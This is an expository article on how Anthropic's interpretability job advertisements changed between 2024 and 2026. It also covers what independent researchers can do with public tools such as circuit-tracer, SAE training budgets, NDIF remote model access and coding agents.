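In April 2024, Anthropic wrote in an advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Interpretability* that superposition was the main obstacle to understanding language models. It believed the problem had gone "from an open research question to primarily an engineering challenge". Its evidence was the 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, since the results for Claude 3 Sonnet hadn't come out yet. Anthropic was recruiting engineers, so it had a reason to describe the problem this way, and the claim was too optimistic. Engineers did make it possible to train SAEs on Sonnet, but larger dictionaries didn't settle whether SAEs find the right features.

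Two years later, in the April 2026 version of its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advertisement, Anthropic made the weaker claim that engineering and infrastructure had become "a bottleneck". It dropped the explanation of superposition and told applicants that their experience with ordinary language models would carry over. Training dictionaries "looks a lot like model pretraining", the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, because both require a stable, fast training job across thousands of chips.

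A thousand chips with 80 gigabytes each have enough memory to train a dictionary with about 5 trillion parameters, nine times as many as in the earlier example for Sonnet. But more chips also shorten the training time, so the real dictionaries may be smaller.

The table compares these two advertisements with three others for engineers. Anthropic had published *ML Infrastructure Engineer, Interpretability* (ML is machine learning) by September 2024. In January 2026 it was using an earlier version of the research engineer advertisement. The most recent of the five, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*, was on a job board in August 2026.

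| Post | Required experience | Preferred skills | Example projects | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research engineer, April 2024 | "Significant" software engineering | Large ML systems, GPUs, Kubernetes, reinforcement learning, large data pipelines | Garcon, pipelines for activations, training on many GPUs, a display of attention patterns | $280,000–520,000 |
| ML infrastructure engineer, 2024 | 5–10+ years of building software | Distributed systems, transformers, GPUs or PyTorch | Collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations, a tool for reading model internals | $280,000–625,000 |
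| Research engineer, January 2026 | 5–10+ years, and some empirical AI research | Distributed systems, transformers, GPUs or PyTorch | Garcon, petabytes of activations, a display of attention patterns | $315,000–560,000 |
| Research engineer, April 2026 | 5–10+ years, no research needed | Distributed systems, memory use, parallelism, inference speed | Garcon, petabytes of activations, a system for steering models at scale | $315,000–560,000 |
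| Infrastructure engineer, August 2026 | Significant experience with secure, scalable systems, no research needed | Cloud systems, Kubernetes, security, storage, scheduling | A secure environment for work on model weights, management of petabytes of data | $320,000–485,000 |

Kubernetes is a program for running software across many machines. Garcon is Anthropic's internal tool for reading a model's activations from a notebook. The salary for the 2024 infrastructure job comes from a job board's copy of the advertisement. None of the salary figures include equity, which Anthropic described in 2024 as a major part of its pay.

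### What was already there in 2024

Much of what sounds new in the 2026 advertisement was already there in April 2024, when Anthropic listed Garcon, Kubernetes and training on many GPUs. It also wanted experience with large-scale ETL ("extract, transform, load"), which means moving data from one system to another and reorganising it on the way. One of the projects was an ETL pipeline for activations.

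The request for 5 to 10 or more years of experience and the mention of petabytes also date from 2024. Anthropic may not have raised its standards when it added the number of years, because "significant" experience could easily mean five years, and a job that paid at least $280,000 was probably never meant for beginners. The company was therefore looking for experienced systems engineers soon after the Sonnet results, and possibly before them.

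The work on running models did change. In 2024 the example projects mostly involved collecting activations, training on them and displaying the results. By April 2026 Anthropic had its own customised inference software for interpretability, and engineers had to build services that let researchers change activations while a model was running. One new example project was a system for doing this at scale, similar to the version of Sonnet that talked about the Golden Gate Bridge but intended for safety research. It replaced a project to display attention patterns, which had been listed since 2024.

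Engineers also had to help with safety audits, which the advertisement describes as having "real deadlines and high reliability expectations". If a job crashes and takes a day to repair, the delay is a bigger problem for an audit that should inform a decision about releasing a model than for most research experiments. Reliability therefore matters more than it did when the main product was a paper.

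Research duties changed most. In April 2024 an engineer's responsibilities included designing experiments and developing methods to reverse-engineer the algorithms in a model's weights. In January 2026 engineers would "implement and analyze" experiments. By April 2026 all the listed responsibilities concerned infrastructure, tools and audits. Anthropic now wanted people who could translate "research needs into engineering solutions", which suggests that others would usually decide what the research needed.

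### Did engineers need research experience?

Anthropic dropped and restored the requirement for research experience several times between 2024 and 2026, so the phrase "no research experience is required" in the April 2026 text does not mark the end of a gradual decline.

In April 2024 Anthropic asked only that engineers want to learn more about interpretability. By May 2024 job boards carried a different version, in which Anthropic asked for a strong record of scientific research and some prior work on interpretability. The preferred skills were still GPUs, Kubernetes and large-scale ETL, so the ideal applicant would have been both an accomplished scientist and an experienced systems engineer. Another copy of this version listed a salary of up to $600,000.

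There can't have been many such people, which may be why the later infrastructure advertisement didn't ask for a scientific record. Or someone may have copied the requirements into the May version by mistake, since they match those for Anthropic's research scientists word for word. The January 2026 request for some experience of empirical AI research is less likely to be a mistake, because it appears in a list written for engineers, though Anthropic dropped it within about three months.

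Dropping it made sense if the company wanted to hire many engineers. In the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Olah, Carter and colleagues estimated that perhaps 50 full-time mechanistic interpretability posts existed worldwide. Anthropic's team held 17 of them, leaving about 33 elsewhere. The team had hired 10 people in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025. It could hardly fill its infrastructure posts from such a small group, but many more people had built large distributed systems.

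### Security, privacy and scheduling

The August 2026 post was for one of the first engineers in a new infrastructure group within the interpretability team. The text comes from a copy on a job board, and such copies can be unreliable. This one lists New York as a location, but its description mentions only San Francisco. The details of the work are still specific enough to be useful.

Anthropic wanted a secure environment in which researchers could experiment directly on the weights of its most advanced models. Anyone who steals a model's weights can copy the model, so a company would normally give as few people as possible access to them. But interpretability researchers need to read and change a model's internals every day. The preferred skills therefore included managing access rights, sandboxing (running programs where they can't affect other systems) and red teaming (attacking one's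 own systems to find weaknesses).

The job also involved privacy, which Anthropic connected with the team's move "from theory into practical application" without saying which data it had in mind. Conversations with users are a likely example. An SAE can be trained on public text, but someone investigating how a model behaved in use may need to read what users wrote to it, and activations saved from those conversations could reveal some of the same information.

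The engineer would also manage petabytes of research data and decide how to share large numbers of chips. Anthropic wanted a permanent system that would show researchers what data they had, control how long they kept it and limit the cost. It also wanted tools that let researchers schedule their own computing jobs.

None of these tasks depends on SAEs, and the advertisement doesn't mention dictionary learning. Anthropic had also changed how it described the team's purpose. In April 2026 it still wrote that the team was working to reverse-engineer trained models, because mechanistic understanding was the most robust way to make advanced systems safe. In August it wrote that the team worked to understand what happens inside models and "applies our best techniques to keep frontier AI safe". This change fits the shift in priorities that Lindsey announced in December, but the team still needed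 people who could handle petabytes of data.

### Scientists still had to write code

The requirements for scientists hardly changed. In an April 2024 copy of its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* advertisement, Anthropic asked for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability. It asked for the same in the January 2026 version, and a job board's copy from May 2026 has the same wording. In both the 2024 and January 2026 versions, Anthropic warned applicants that the field's first textbook was "years away".

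Scientists were also expected to do engineering. Anthropic told them to view research and engineering as "two sides of the same coin" and said that every team member writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. Building infrastructure for experiments stayed on the list of responsibilities, and the January 2026 version added one more, creating and analysing new features and circuits.

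By April 2026 an engineer could join the team without any research experience, but a scientist still had to be able to program. In 2024 Anthropic ended its advertisements for both posts by saying that it had no boundaries between engineering and research and expected all technical staff to contribute to both. It left this sentence out of the 2026 versions. The sentence was part of a general description of the company, so its removal may have had nothing to do with interpretability, but it is consistent with the changes in the engineers' duties.

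Research engineers' maximum advertised pay also caught up with scientists'. In 2024 the maximum was $520,000 for engineers and $600,000 for scientists. In January 2026 both ranges ran from $315,000 to $560,000, so the gap closed partly because the scientists' maximum fell. This is weak evidence that engineers had become scarcer, because large companies often set salary ranges for many teams at once.

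Management was a separate job from early on. The April 2024 advertisement *Team Manager, Interpretability* listed at least a year of technical experience as something strong candidates might have. *Research Manager, Interpretability*, published in January 2026, described a manager who would work alongside a separate research lead and look after hiring, careers and the progress of projects. The manager would need a technical background, but familiarity with interpretability was only an advantage. Anthropic had no such post open and was using the page to collect expressions of interest, though it was hiring more scientists and engineers.

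### What engineers and academics usually lack

In the April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Sam Zimmerman of Anthropic advised people who wanted to join the field. He wrote that it needs a mix of skills that many common careers don't provide, and that the skills people lack depend on where they have worked.

People who had mostly worked as engineers often had to spend time on the fundamentals of machine learning. They also had to get used to basic science, where it may be unclear what a good answer would look like. An engineer can usually check whether a data pipeline delivers the right data on time, but Bricken and colleagues had no similar test for whether an SAE had found the right features.

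In Zimmerman's experience, academics often hadn't worked much with large, complicated codebases or in fast-moving teams. He recommended that they learn to write clean code that performs reasonably well and get used to sharing a codebase. They could practise by fixing bugs or adding tests in established open-source projects, where experienced developers would review their changes. Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking required much the same skills.

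Zimmerman assumed that individuals would broaden their skills. This is consistent with the narrower engineering post a year later if people learn part of the other discipline after joining. In the April 2026 advertisement, Anthropic still wanted engineers who were extremely curious about unfamiliar subjects and comfortable working closely with researchers, and it listed basic knowledge of transformers among the preferred skills.

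The team needed more skills in 2026 than in 2024, and Anthropic responded mostly by giving engineers more specialised jobs. Engineers needed less research experience than some earlier advertisements required, but deeper knowledge of systems. Anthropic still expected scientists to do some of everything, so their advertised job became little easier. In practice, scientists with good infrastructure probably spend less time building it, but the advertisements can't show that.

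### How many posts are there now?

The estimate of 50 posts is the best figure for 2024, because the people who made it ran about a third of the field. The closest later figure covers only one part of the field, the approach that Google DeepMind's team had adopted. *Pragmatic interpretability*, an entry in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety for 2025, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working full-time on that approach.

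If that is right, this one approach had about as many people at the end of 2025 as the whole field had in April 2024. But the figure is rough. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* says its reviewers aren't specialists in most of the subjects they cover and spent about two hours on each entry. It lists the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, under pragmatic interpretability, though neither works on it full-time. The reviewers also counted full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one, while Olah and colleagues counted posts.

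Anthropic hasn't published a newer figure for the size of its team alongside these advertisements. The two attribution graph papers of March 2025 had 27 authors, ten more people than the team had a year earlier, although some of them may have worked elsewhere in the company. The field has almost certainly grown since 2024, but these numbers don't show what share of the new people are engineers.

### Other employers

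Goodfire also looked for engineers with systems experience, but it wanted them to know more about machine learning. Its 2025 advertisement *Research Engineer, Training Infrastructure* required at least four years of machine learning engineering, including two with large models. Applicants had to understand post-training, including reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, and have experience of training across several machines. Familiarity with interpretability was preferred but not required, even though interpretability is the company's main business.

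For another post that August, Goodfire asked for at least five years' experience in machine learning infrastructure, research engineering or systems programming, and wanted people comfortable working across research and engineering. Both posts paid $180,000 to $350,000, well below Anthropic's range.

FAR.AI, an independent research institute, made less of a distinction between scientists and engineers. Its advertisement for a *Research Engineer* describes "significant overlap between scientist and engineer", and all its technical employees have the same job title. But Stanford University advertised a separate one-year post of *Interpretability Research Engineer* in 2026, so the distinction isn't limited to companies.

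Size probably explains some of the difference. A team of five can't employ one specialist in storage and another in security, so its members have to cover more of the work themselves. But size doesn't explain all of it, because Google DeepMind is a very large company and its Gemma Scope team still combined research and engineering. None of these advertisements are from Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the strongest evidence for specialisation comes from Anthropic alone.

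As well as people who could build systems, Anthropic wanted people who could choose research problems. In November 2026 it invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and very senior engineers to apply for a residency of six weeks to six months. The programme covers AI safety in general and doesn't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic said that as models improve, research depends increasingly on the ability "to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing". It offered the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, slightly more than it had offered the infrastructure engineer in August.

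## What someone outside a large laboratory can do

In 2026, one person with a rented GPU can trace a prompt through a small open-weight model in a day and train a small SAE for about ten dollars. The same person can't inspect the internals of Claude, GPT or Gemini. Between these extremes, their options depend mostly on what other people have released.

### Tracing a prompt

Michael Hanna had helped to analyse by hand how GPT-2 Small completes the dates of wars. In 2025 he and Mateusz Piotrowski, as fellows in an Anthropic research programme, wrote a free library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. A newcomer could follow the same steps:

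1. Choose a model and a set of transcoders for it. The library downloads both if the user gives their names.
2. Enter the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The library works backwards from the most likely next tokens, using at most ten of them, and calculates the connections.
3. Prune the graph.
4. Label the remaining features in a browser, and group those for Texas.
5. Make a second graph with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and find the features for California.
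6. Return to the first prompt. Multiply the strengths of the Texas features by −4, set the California features to ten times their original strength, and see what the model predicts.

Before the change, Gemma gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. Afterwards it gave "Sacramento" 30% and "Austin" 9%, so this small model also seems to work out the state before the capital. The test has the same weaknesses as the one on Haiku, because the researchers changed the features by large amounts and chose which layers to change. In their joint report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add that Gemma's graph contains shortcuts from "Dallas" to "Austin", and that the mechanisms they found in small models were often less exciting than those in Haiku.

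Memory would be the main technical obstacle if the library didn't deal with it. The larger of the two released CLTs for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million features and therefore about 84 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the model. The library keeps the decoder matrices on disk and loads them only when needed. It can also limit the number of features in a graph. Longer prompts activate more features, and the table of connections grows with the square of the number of features in the graph. With 7,500 features, the limit that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used to save memory, the table has about 56 million entries. With 100,000 features, it would have 10 billion entries, which take up 40 gigabytes at four bytes each.

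Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 gigabytes of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. Google Colab offers 15 gigabytes for free. Neuronpedia runs the library on its servers for people who don't want to write code, and its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025. The choice of models has grown since then. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer*, another developer's copy of the library, lists transcoders for Qwen3 up to 14 billion parameters, for gpt-oss-20b, and for every size of Gemma 3 up to 27 billion.

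Steps 1 to 3 take a few lines of code. The labels in step 4 and the test in step 6 still require the kind of judgement the Anthropic researchers needed for Haiku.

### What an SAE costs to train

Someone who needs features that nobody has released must train their own dictionary. The estimates below compare a small SAE with a large one, and rest on these assumptions:

- The GPU is an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, rented for $3 an hour.
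- It performs 200 trillion operations per second. Ameisen and colleagues' published estimates imply about 500 trillion, so this allows for less polished code.
- The SAE reads the middle layer, so the language model has to run only halfway, at two operations per parameter.
- The small SAE trains on 1 billion tokens, about three times as many as Draye and colleagues used for their CLT. The large one trains on 16 billion, like the largest SAEs in Gemma Scope.

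| | Small SAE | Large SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| Features | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| SAE parameters | 75 million | 7.5 billion |
| Operations per token to produce the activation | 2 billion | 9 billion |
| Operations per token to train the SAE | 0.45 billion | 45 billion |
| Total operations | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 8.7 × 10²⁰ |
| GPU time | 3.4 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Cost | $10 | $3,600 |
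| Memory for training at 16 bytes per parameter | 1.2 GB | 120 GB |

The costs depend on the price and speed of the GPU, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the large SAE would still cost hundreds of times as much as the small one.

Producing the activations accounts for about four fifths of the small SAE's cost. Someone who wants to compare five values of λ can therefore train all five SAEs at once on the same activations for about $18 instead of $51. For the large SAE, about five sixths of the cost comes from training the dictionary, so sharing activations saves much less.

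Neither project needs a large disk, because each SAE can train from a constantly refilled store of a million activations, which takes up less than 8 gigabytes in either case. Saving all the activations at two bytes per number would take 4.6 terabytes for the small SAE and 115 terabytes for the large one.

The large SAE doesn't fit on the GPU with ordinary training settings. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that they could store a transcoder's parameters at two bytes each and, in some cases, the optimizer's running averages at one byte each. If this also worked here, and the gradients took two bytes each, the SAE would need about 45 gigabytes and Gemma another 18. That would leave 17 gigabytes for the data passing through, which is tight. Renting a second GPU would be simpler and would cut the training time from 50 days to about 25 for roughly the same total price.

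Software could lower the cost further. By August 2025, PyTorch's standard function for sparse matrices was almost as fast as the kernels OpenAI's researchers had written to skip multiplications by zero. In EleutherAI's comparison, included in the joint report, a decoding step took 0.87 seconds with PyTorch's function and 0.84 seconds with OpenAI's kernel. In theory, skipping zeros could make SAE training up to six times faster, which would lower the cost of the large SAE to about $1,100. The real saving would be smaller, because memory speed limits these functions.

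These figures cover one successful run. A beginner might need ten attempts to find a good learning rate and value of λ, which would cost about $100 for the small SAE and $36,000 for the large one. People learn to train networks mostly by watching runs fail, and a large laboratory can afford many more failed runs.

The budget doesn't cover the biggest projects. At the same price, the CLT for Gemma 2 2B in Ameisen and colleagues' estimates would cost only $630, but it would need at least 14 GPUs. Training an SAE with 34 million features, using the width and number of tokens assumed earlier for Claude 3 Sonnet, would cost about $540,000, not counting the cost of running Sonnet.

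### Released dictionaries and shared servers

Most people don't need to train a dictionary, because they can download one. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced that Neuronpedia users could search more than 64 million features from ten versions of Gemma 3. Both companies and individuals supply dictionaries. Neuronpedia lists a collection from Alibaba, SAEs that David Chanin trained for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and one that Bartosz Cywinski trained for a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

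Chanin also develops SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs. It includes several common types, such as JumpReLU, so users can start from working code. They still have to choose the settings and decide whether the features mean anything. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAE Bench, a set of eight tests with results for more than 200 SAEs that users can compare their own SAEs with.

Some of the systems work that Goodfire did for Kimi K2 Thinking is now available as a free program. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes software built on the inference server vLLM that can read and change activations at 34 places in a model. In the developers' own tests on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processed more than 40 times as many tokens per second as the widely used Transformers library. The software includes a calculator that finds the smallest suitable GPU for a given model.

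None of this makes a very large model fit on one GPU. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or at least 11 GPUs. Renting them would cost $33 an hour, even while the researcher was only thinking about the next experiment. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, keeps models like this loaded and shares them among many users. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how it works:

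1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code with the NNsight library, for example to set three neurons in one layer to 10 and save the model's prediction.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code immediately. It records each operation, and the place where it connects to the model, in what the developers call an intervention graph.
3. If the researcher adds the setting "remote=True", NNsight sends this graph to NDIF as a small text file.
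4. NDIF carries out the operations while the model runs, and returns only the values that the researcher asked to save.

Changing three neurons in this way made Llama 3.1 8B produce "lie" instead of "truth". When a model runs on many GPUs, NDIF's software divides it among them, a task that caused Goodfire so much trouble, so the researcher needs to understand only the experiment and not the server. NDIF gives out free access keys, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* gives a figure of more than 100 universities and laboratories.

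In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) describe a trial of a similar service at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, with eight GPUs of 48 gigabytes each. GPT-2 Small occupied one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model two, and a 70-billion-parameter model the other five. Twenty-nine researchers applied, and the team accepted 16 from seven countries. Participants sent more than 700 requests on the busiest day and rated ease of use at 4.2 out of 5. The team had chosen people with experience in interpretability, so the rating doesn't show that beginners would find the service easy to use.

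The participants' main complaints were interrupted experiments and slow downloads of activations. Remote access works best when there is little data to download. A billion activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fill about 16 terabytes, which would take 15 days to download at 100 megabits per second, so training an SAE this way would be impractical. Researchers could in principle train a linear probe on the server, since NNsight supports training loops, and download only the probe's weights.

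### Research with public tools

The studies that need the fewest resources start from existing attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group features automatically and uses public software for every earlier step. The evidence in *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about the same project, comes only from short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B.

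Researchers can also use small models to answer open questions. To study a question from linguistics, Hanna and Aaron Mueller examined how Llama 3.2 1B, a model with a billion parameters, processes the opening "Because the suspect changed the file". The sentence could continue with "he was arrested", which makes the file the thing the suspect changed, or with "was discarded", which makes the file the subject of a new clause. They found features that track where a clause ends, and changing these features altered how the model continued the sentence.

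Other projects avoid language models. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created artificial activations with known features, so that they could check directly what an SAE had found. Chanin did this work as a fellow of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper for 2026. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several known problems with SAEs, including low reconstruction error alongside poor features. It also identifies a new problem, in which matching pursuit SAEs improve their reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition.

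Training new transcoders is more ambitious but still possible. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained them for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that can process images, then relied on human experts to work out the circuits. At the price assumed here, the training run for Draye and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder would cost about $400. But developing the software took more than one run, and they thank the German government and three private funders. A university group with grants can do this more easily than someone paying for it themselves.

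Some contributions come from people with other jobs. Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences and machine learning, applied a method from systems biology to attribution graphs. The method looks for small patterns of connections that recur in a network. His program works on any graph in Neuronpedia's format, so he didn't have to build a tracing system first.

Few of these projects were completely independent of large laboratories. Two Anthropic researchers mentored Hanna and Piotrowski, and Anthropic notes that its first public graphs for Gemma used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope.

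### How much engineering can coding agents do?

*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) says that starting research is often "a matter of a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". Lin, Chanin and Hanna have an interest in this claim, because they run or contribute to tools that benefit from having more users, but they also gave examples. One was Zach Goldfine, who built a program that helps coding agents replicate published papers while he was still taking an online course in interpretability. A user names a paper and a model, and the agent runs the experiments, on a laptop if the model is small enough. Goldfine used the program to produce a draft replication, on six open-weight models, of Anthropic's study of emotion concepts. Lin and colleagues still wanted to see replications like this compared with ones done by hand.

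Agents do best when a program can score their work. Chanin asked Claude to improve SAEs on his synthetic benchmark and left it running overnight. The score was F1, which reaches 1 only if an SAE detects every occurrence of the true features with no false alarms. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports that F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95. A day later, after occasional suggestions from Chanin, it reached 0.97, matching a probe trained with the correct answers. Claude had found a 2010 dictionary learning paper that Chanin didn't know and had turned its algorithm into an encoder. In the comments, another researcher said their own Claude agents had reached 0.989 with a different method.

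Anthropic's researchers needed a lot of experience to choose settings for their 2024 recipe, so an agent that can do this replaces a valuable skill, even if much of this kind of research is trying out different settings, as one commenter suspected. The bigger limitation is that nobody has a list of a real language model's true features. Researchers therefore can't calculate the same score for real models, and improvements on artificial data may not carry over to them.

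Agents can also help with systems engineering. Lin built interp-engine with AI assistance and expects most people to use it through their own agents. He directed the work closely and checked its results for more than 50 models against those of other programs, which exposed errors in some of those programs. An experienced developer can evidently build infrastructure faster this way. It's less clear that a beginner could, since they may not know which comparisons to make. An agent trying only to lower an SAE's loss would also have no reason to look for mislabelled activations, which leave the loss unchanged.

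Agents have also started to interpret circuits and review research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent that designs its own experiments to explain the parts of a circuit. Its results looked competitive with earlier human analyses, but an agent may remember a published circuit. The paper therefore proposes a test that doesn't need a published answer and is based on whether components function similarly.

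In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that checks the code and data behind interpretability papers. It agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and raised 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Tools like this could help people who have no colleague to look over their code.

### Learning, publishing and getting hired

Learning the methods has probably become easier. In September 2025 Neel Nanda still considered the field unusually easy to learn alone, because it has plenty of teaching material, needs little computing power and gives quick results. He advised beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects lasting one to five days each. He thought they should know how to use an SAE but didn't need to know how to train one. One of his exercises is to average a small model's activations over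 32 happy prompts and over 32 sad ones, then add the difference between the averages to make the model sound happier. This would have worked on a free GPU several years earlier, but beginners in 2026 have better tools and coding agents. Nanda thought better language models explained much of the improvement he had seen in the people he mentored, though he may also have had stronger applicants.

People with little computing power can still publish. Nanda found that newcomers in his full-time mentoring programme often published at a leading conference within a few months. They were a selected group and met an experienced researcher every week, so someone working alone would probably take longer. Nanda also thought the time for small refinements of SAEs had passed. Another slightly better SAE is worth less as a paper when anyone can train an SAE for ten dollars.

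Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded how the models studied scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models existed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering problems held researchers back, but the same figure shows that researchers could publish without using larger models. The survey dates from 2024, before most of the tools described here.

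People who rely on released dictionaries can only study the parts of a model that those dictionaries cover. For Llama 3.3 70B, Neuronpedia offers features from a dictionary that Goodfire trained on layer 50 of the model's 80 layers. A researcher can use them to study what the model represents at that layer, but not to draw an attribution graph, which requires a transcoder for every MLP layer. Anyone who wants a graph has to train 80 transcoders or choose a smaller model.

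Getting hired is harder than publishing, at least for engineers. Nanda warned that his advice prepares people for independent research and often for academic groups, but that most companies expect much stronger engineering. Their researchers share a large codebase with hundreds of other people, and he thought the skills needed to work this way take much longer to learn. Published research is still the best evidence an applicant can offer for a research post. But Anthropic's job advertisements describe engineering work such as managing petabytes of data or training on thousands of chips, which an engineer can't practise on one rented GPU. They would more likely learn it in another company's infrastructure team.

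The available numbers don't show whether outsiders' share of the field has grown or shrunk. Neuronpedia's 7,000 graphs could come from a few hundred users or from several thousand who tried it once. The NDIF figure counts institutions, not people. The European trial turned away 13 of its 29 applicants, which suggests some unmet demand for shared GPUs, but the group is too small to represent the field. To settle the question, someone would need to track authors' employers, workshop submissions and places on training programmes over several years.

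### Studying the newest models

Access to the strongest commercial models has hardly improved for outsiders. As NDIF points out, users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can send and receive text but can't observe or change the computation in between. Coding agents and cheaper GPUs don't solve this, because the companies keep the weights secret.

Outsiders can test a method on an open-weight model, but that doesn't check what a company reported about its own model. Hanna and colleagues found "Texas" features in Gemma, which makes it more plausible that Haiku has them too. If they had found none, Haiku might still have had them, because larger models can work differently. For example, Haiku chose some of its rhyming words before starting the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* links this kind of planning to a model's size, so a researcher who found none in a small model would have learned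 little about Haiku.

The largest open-weight models are a partial substitute, because anyone may inspect them and they are much closer to the best commercial models than Gemma 2 2B is. At the price assumed here, the GPUs for Goodfire's harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking would have cost about $1,400. A small organisation could afford that, but it would also need someone who could make the software work.
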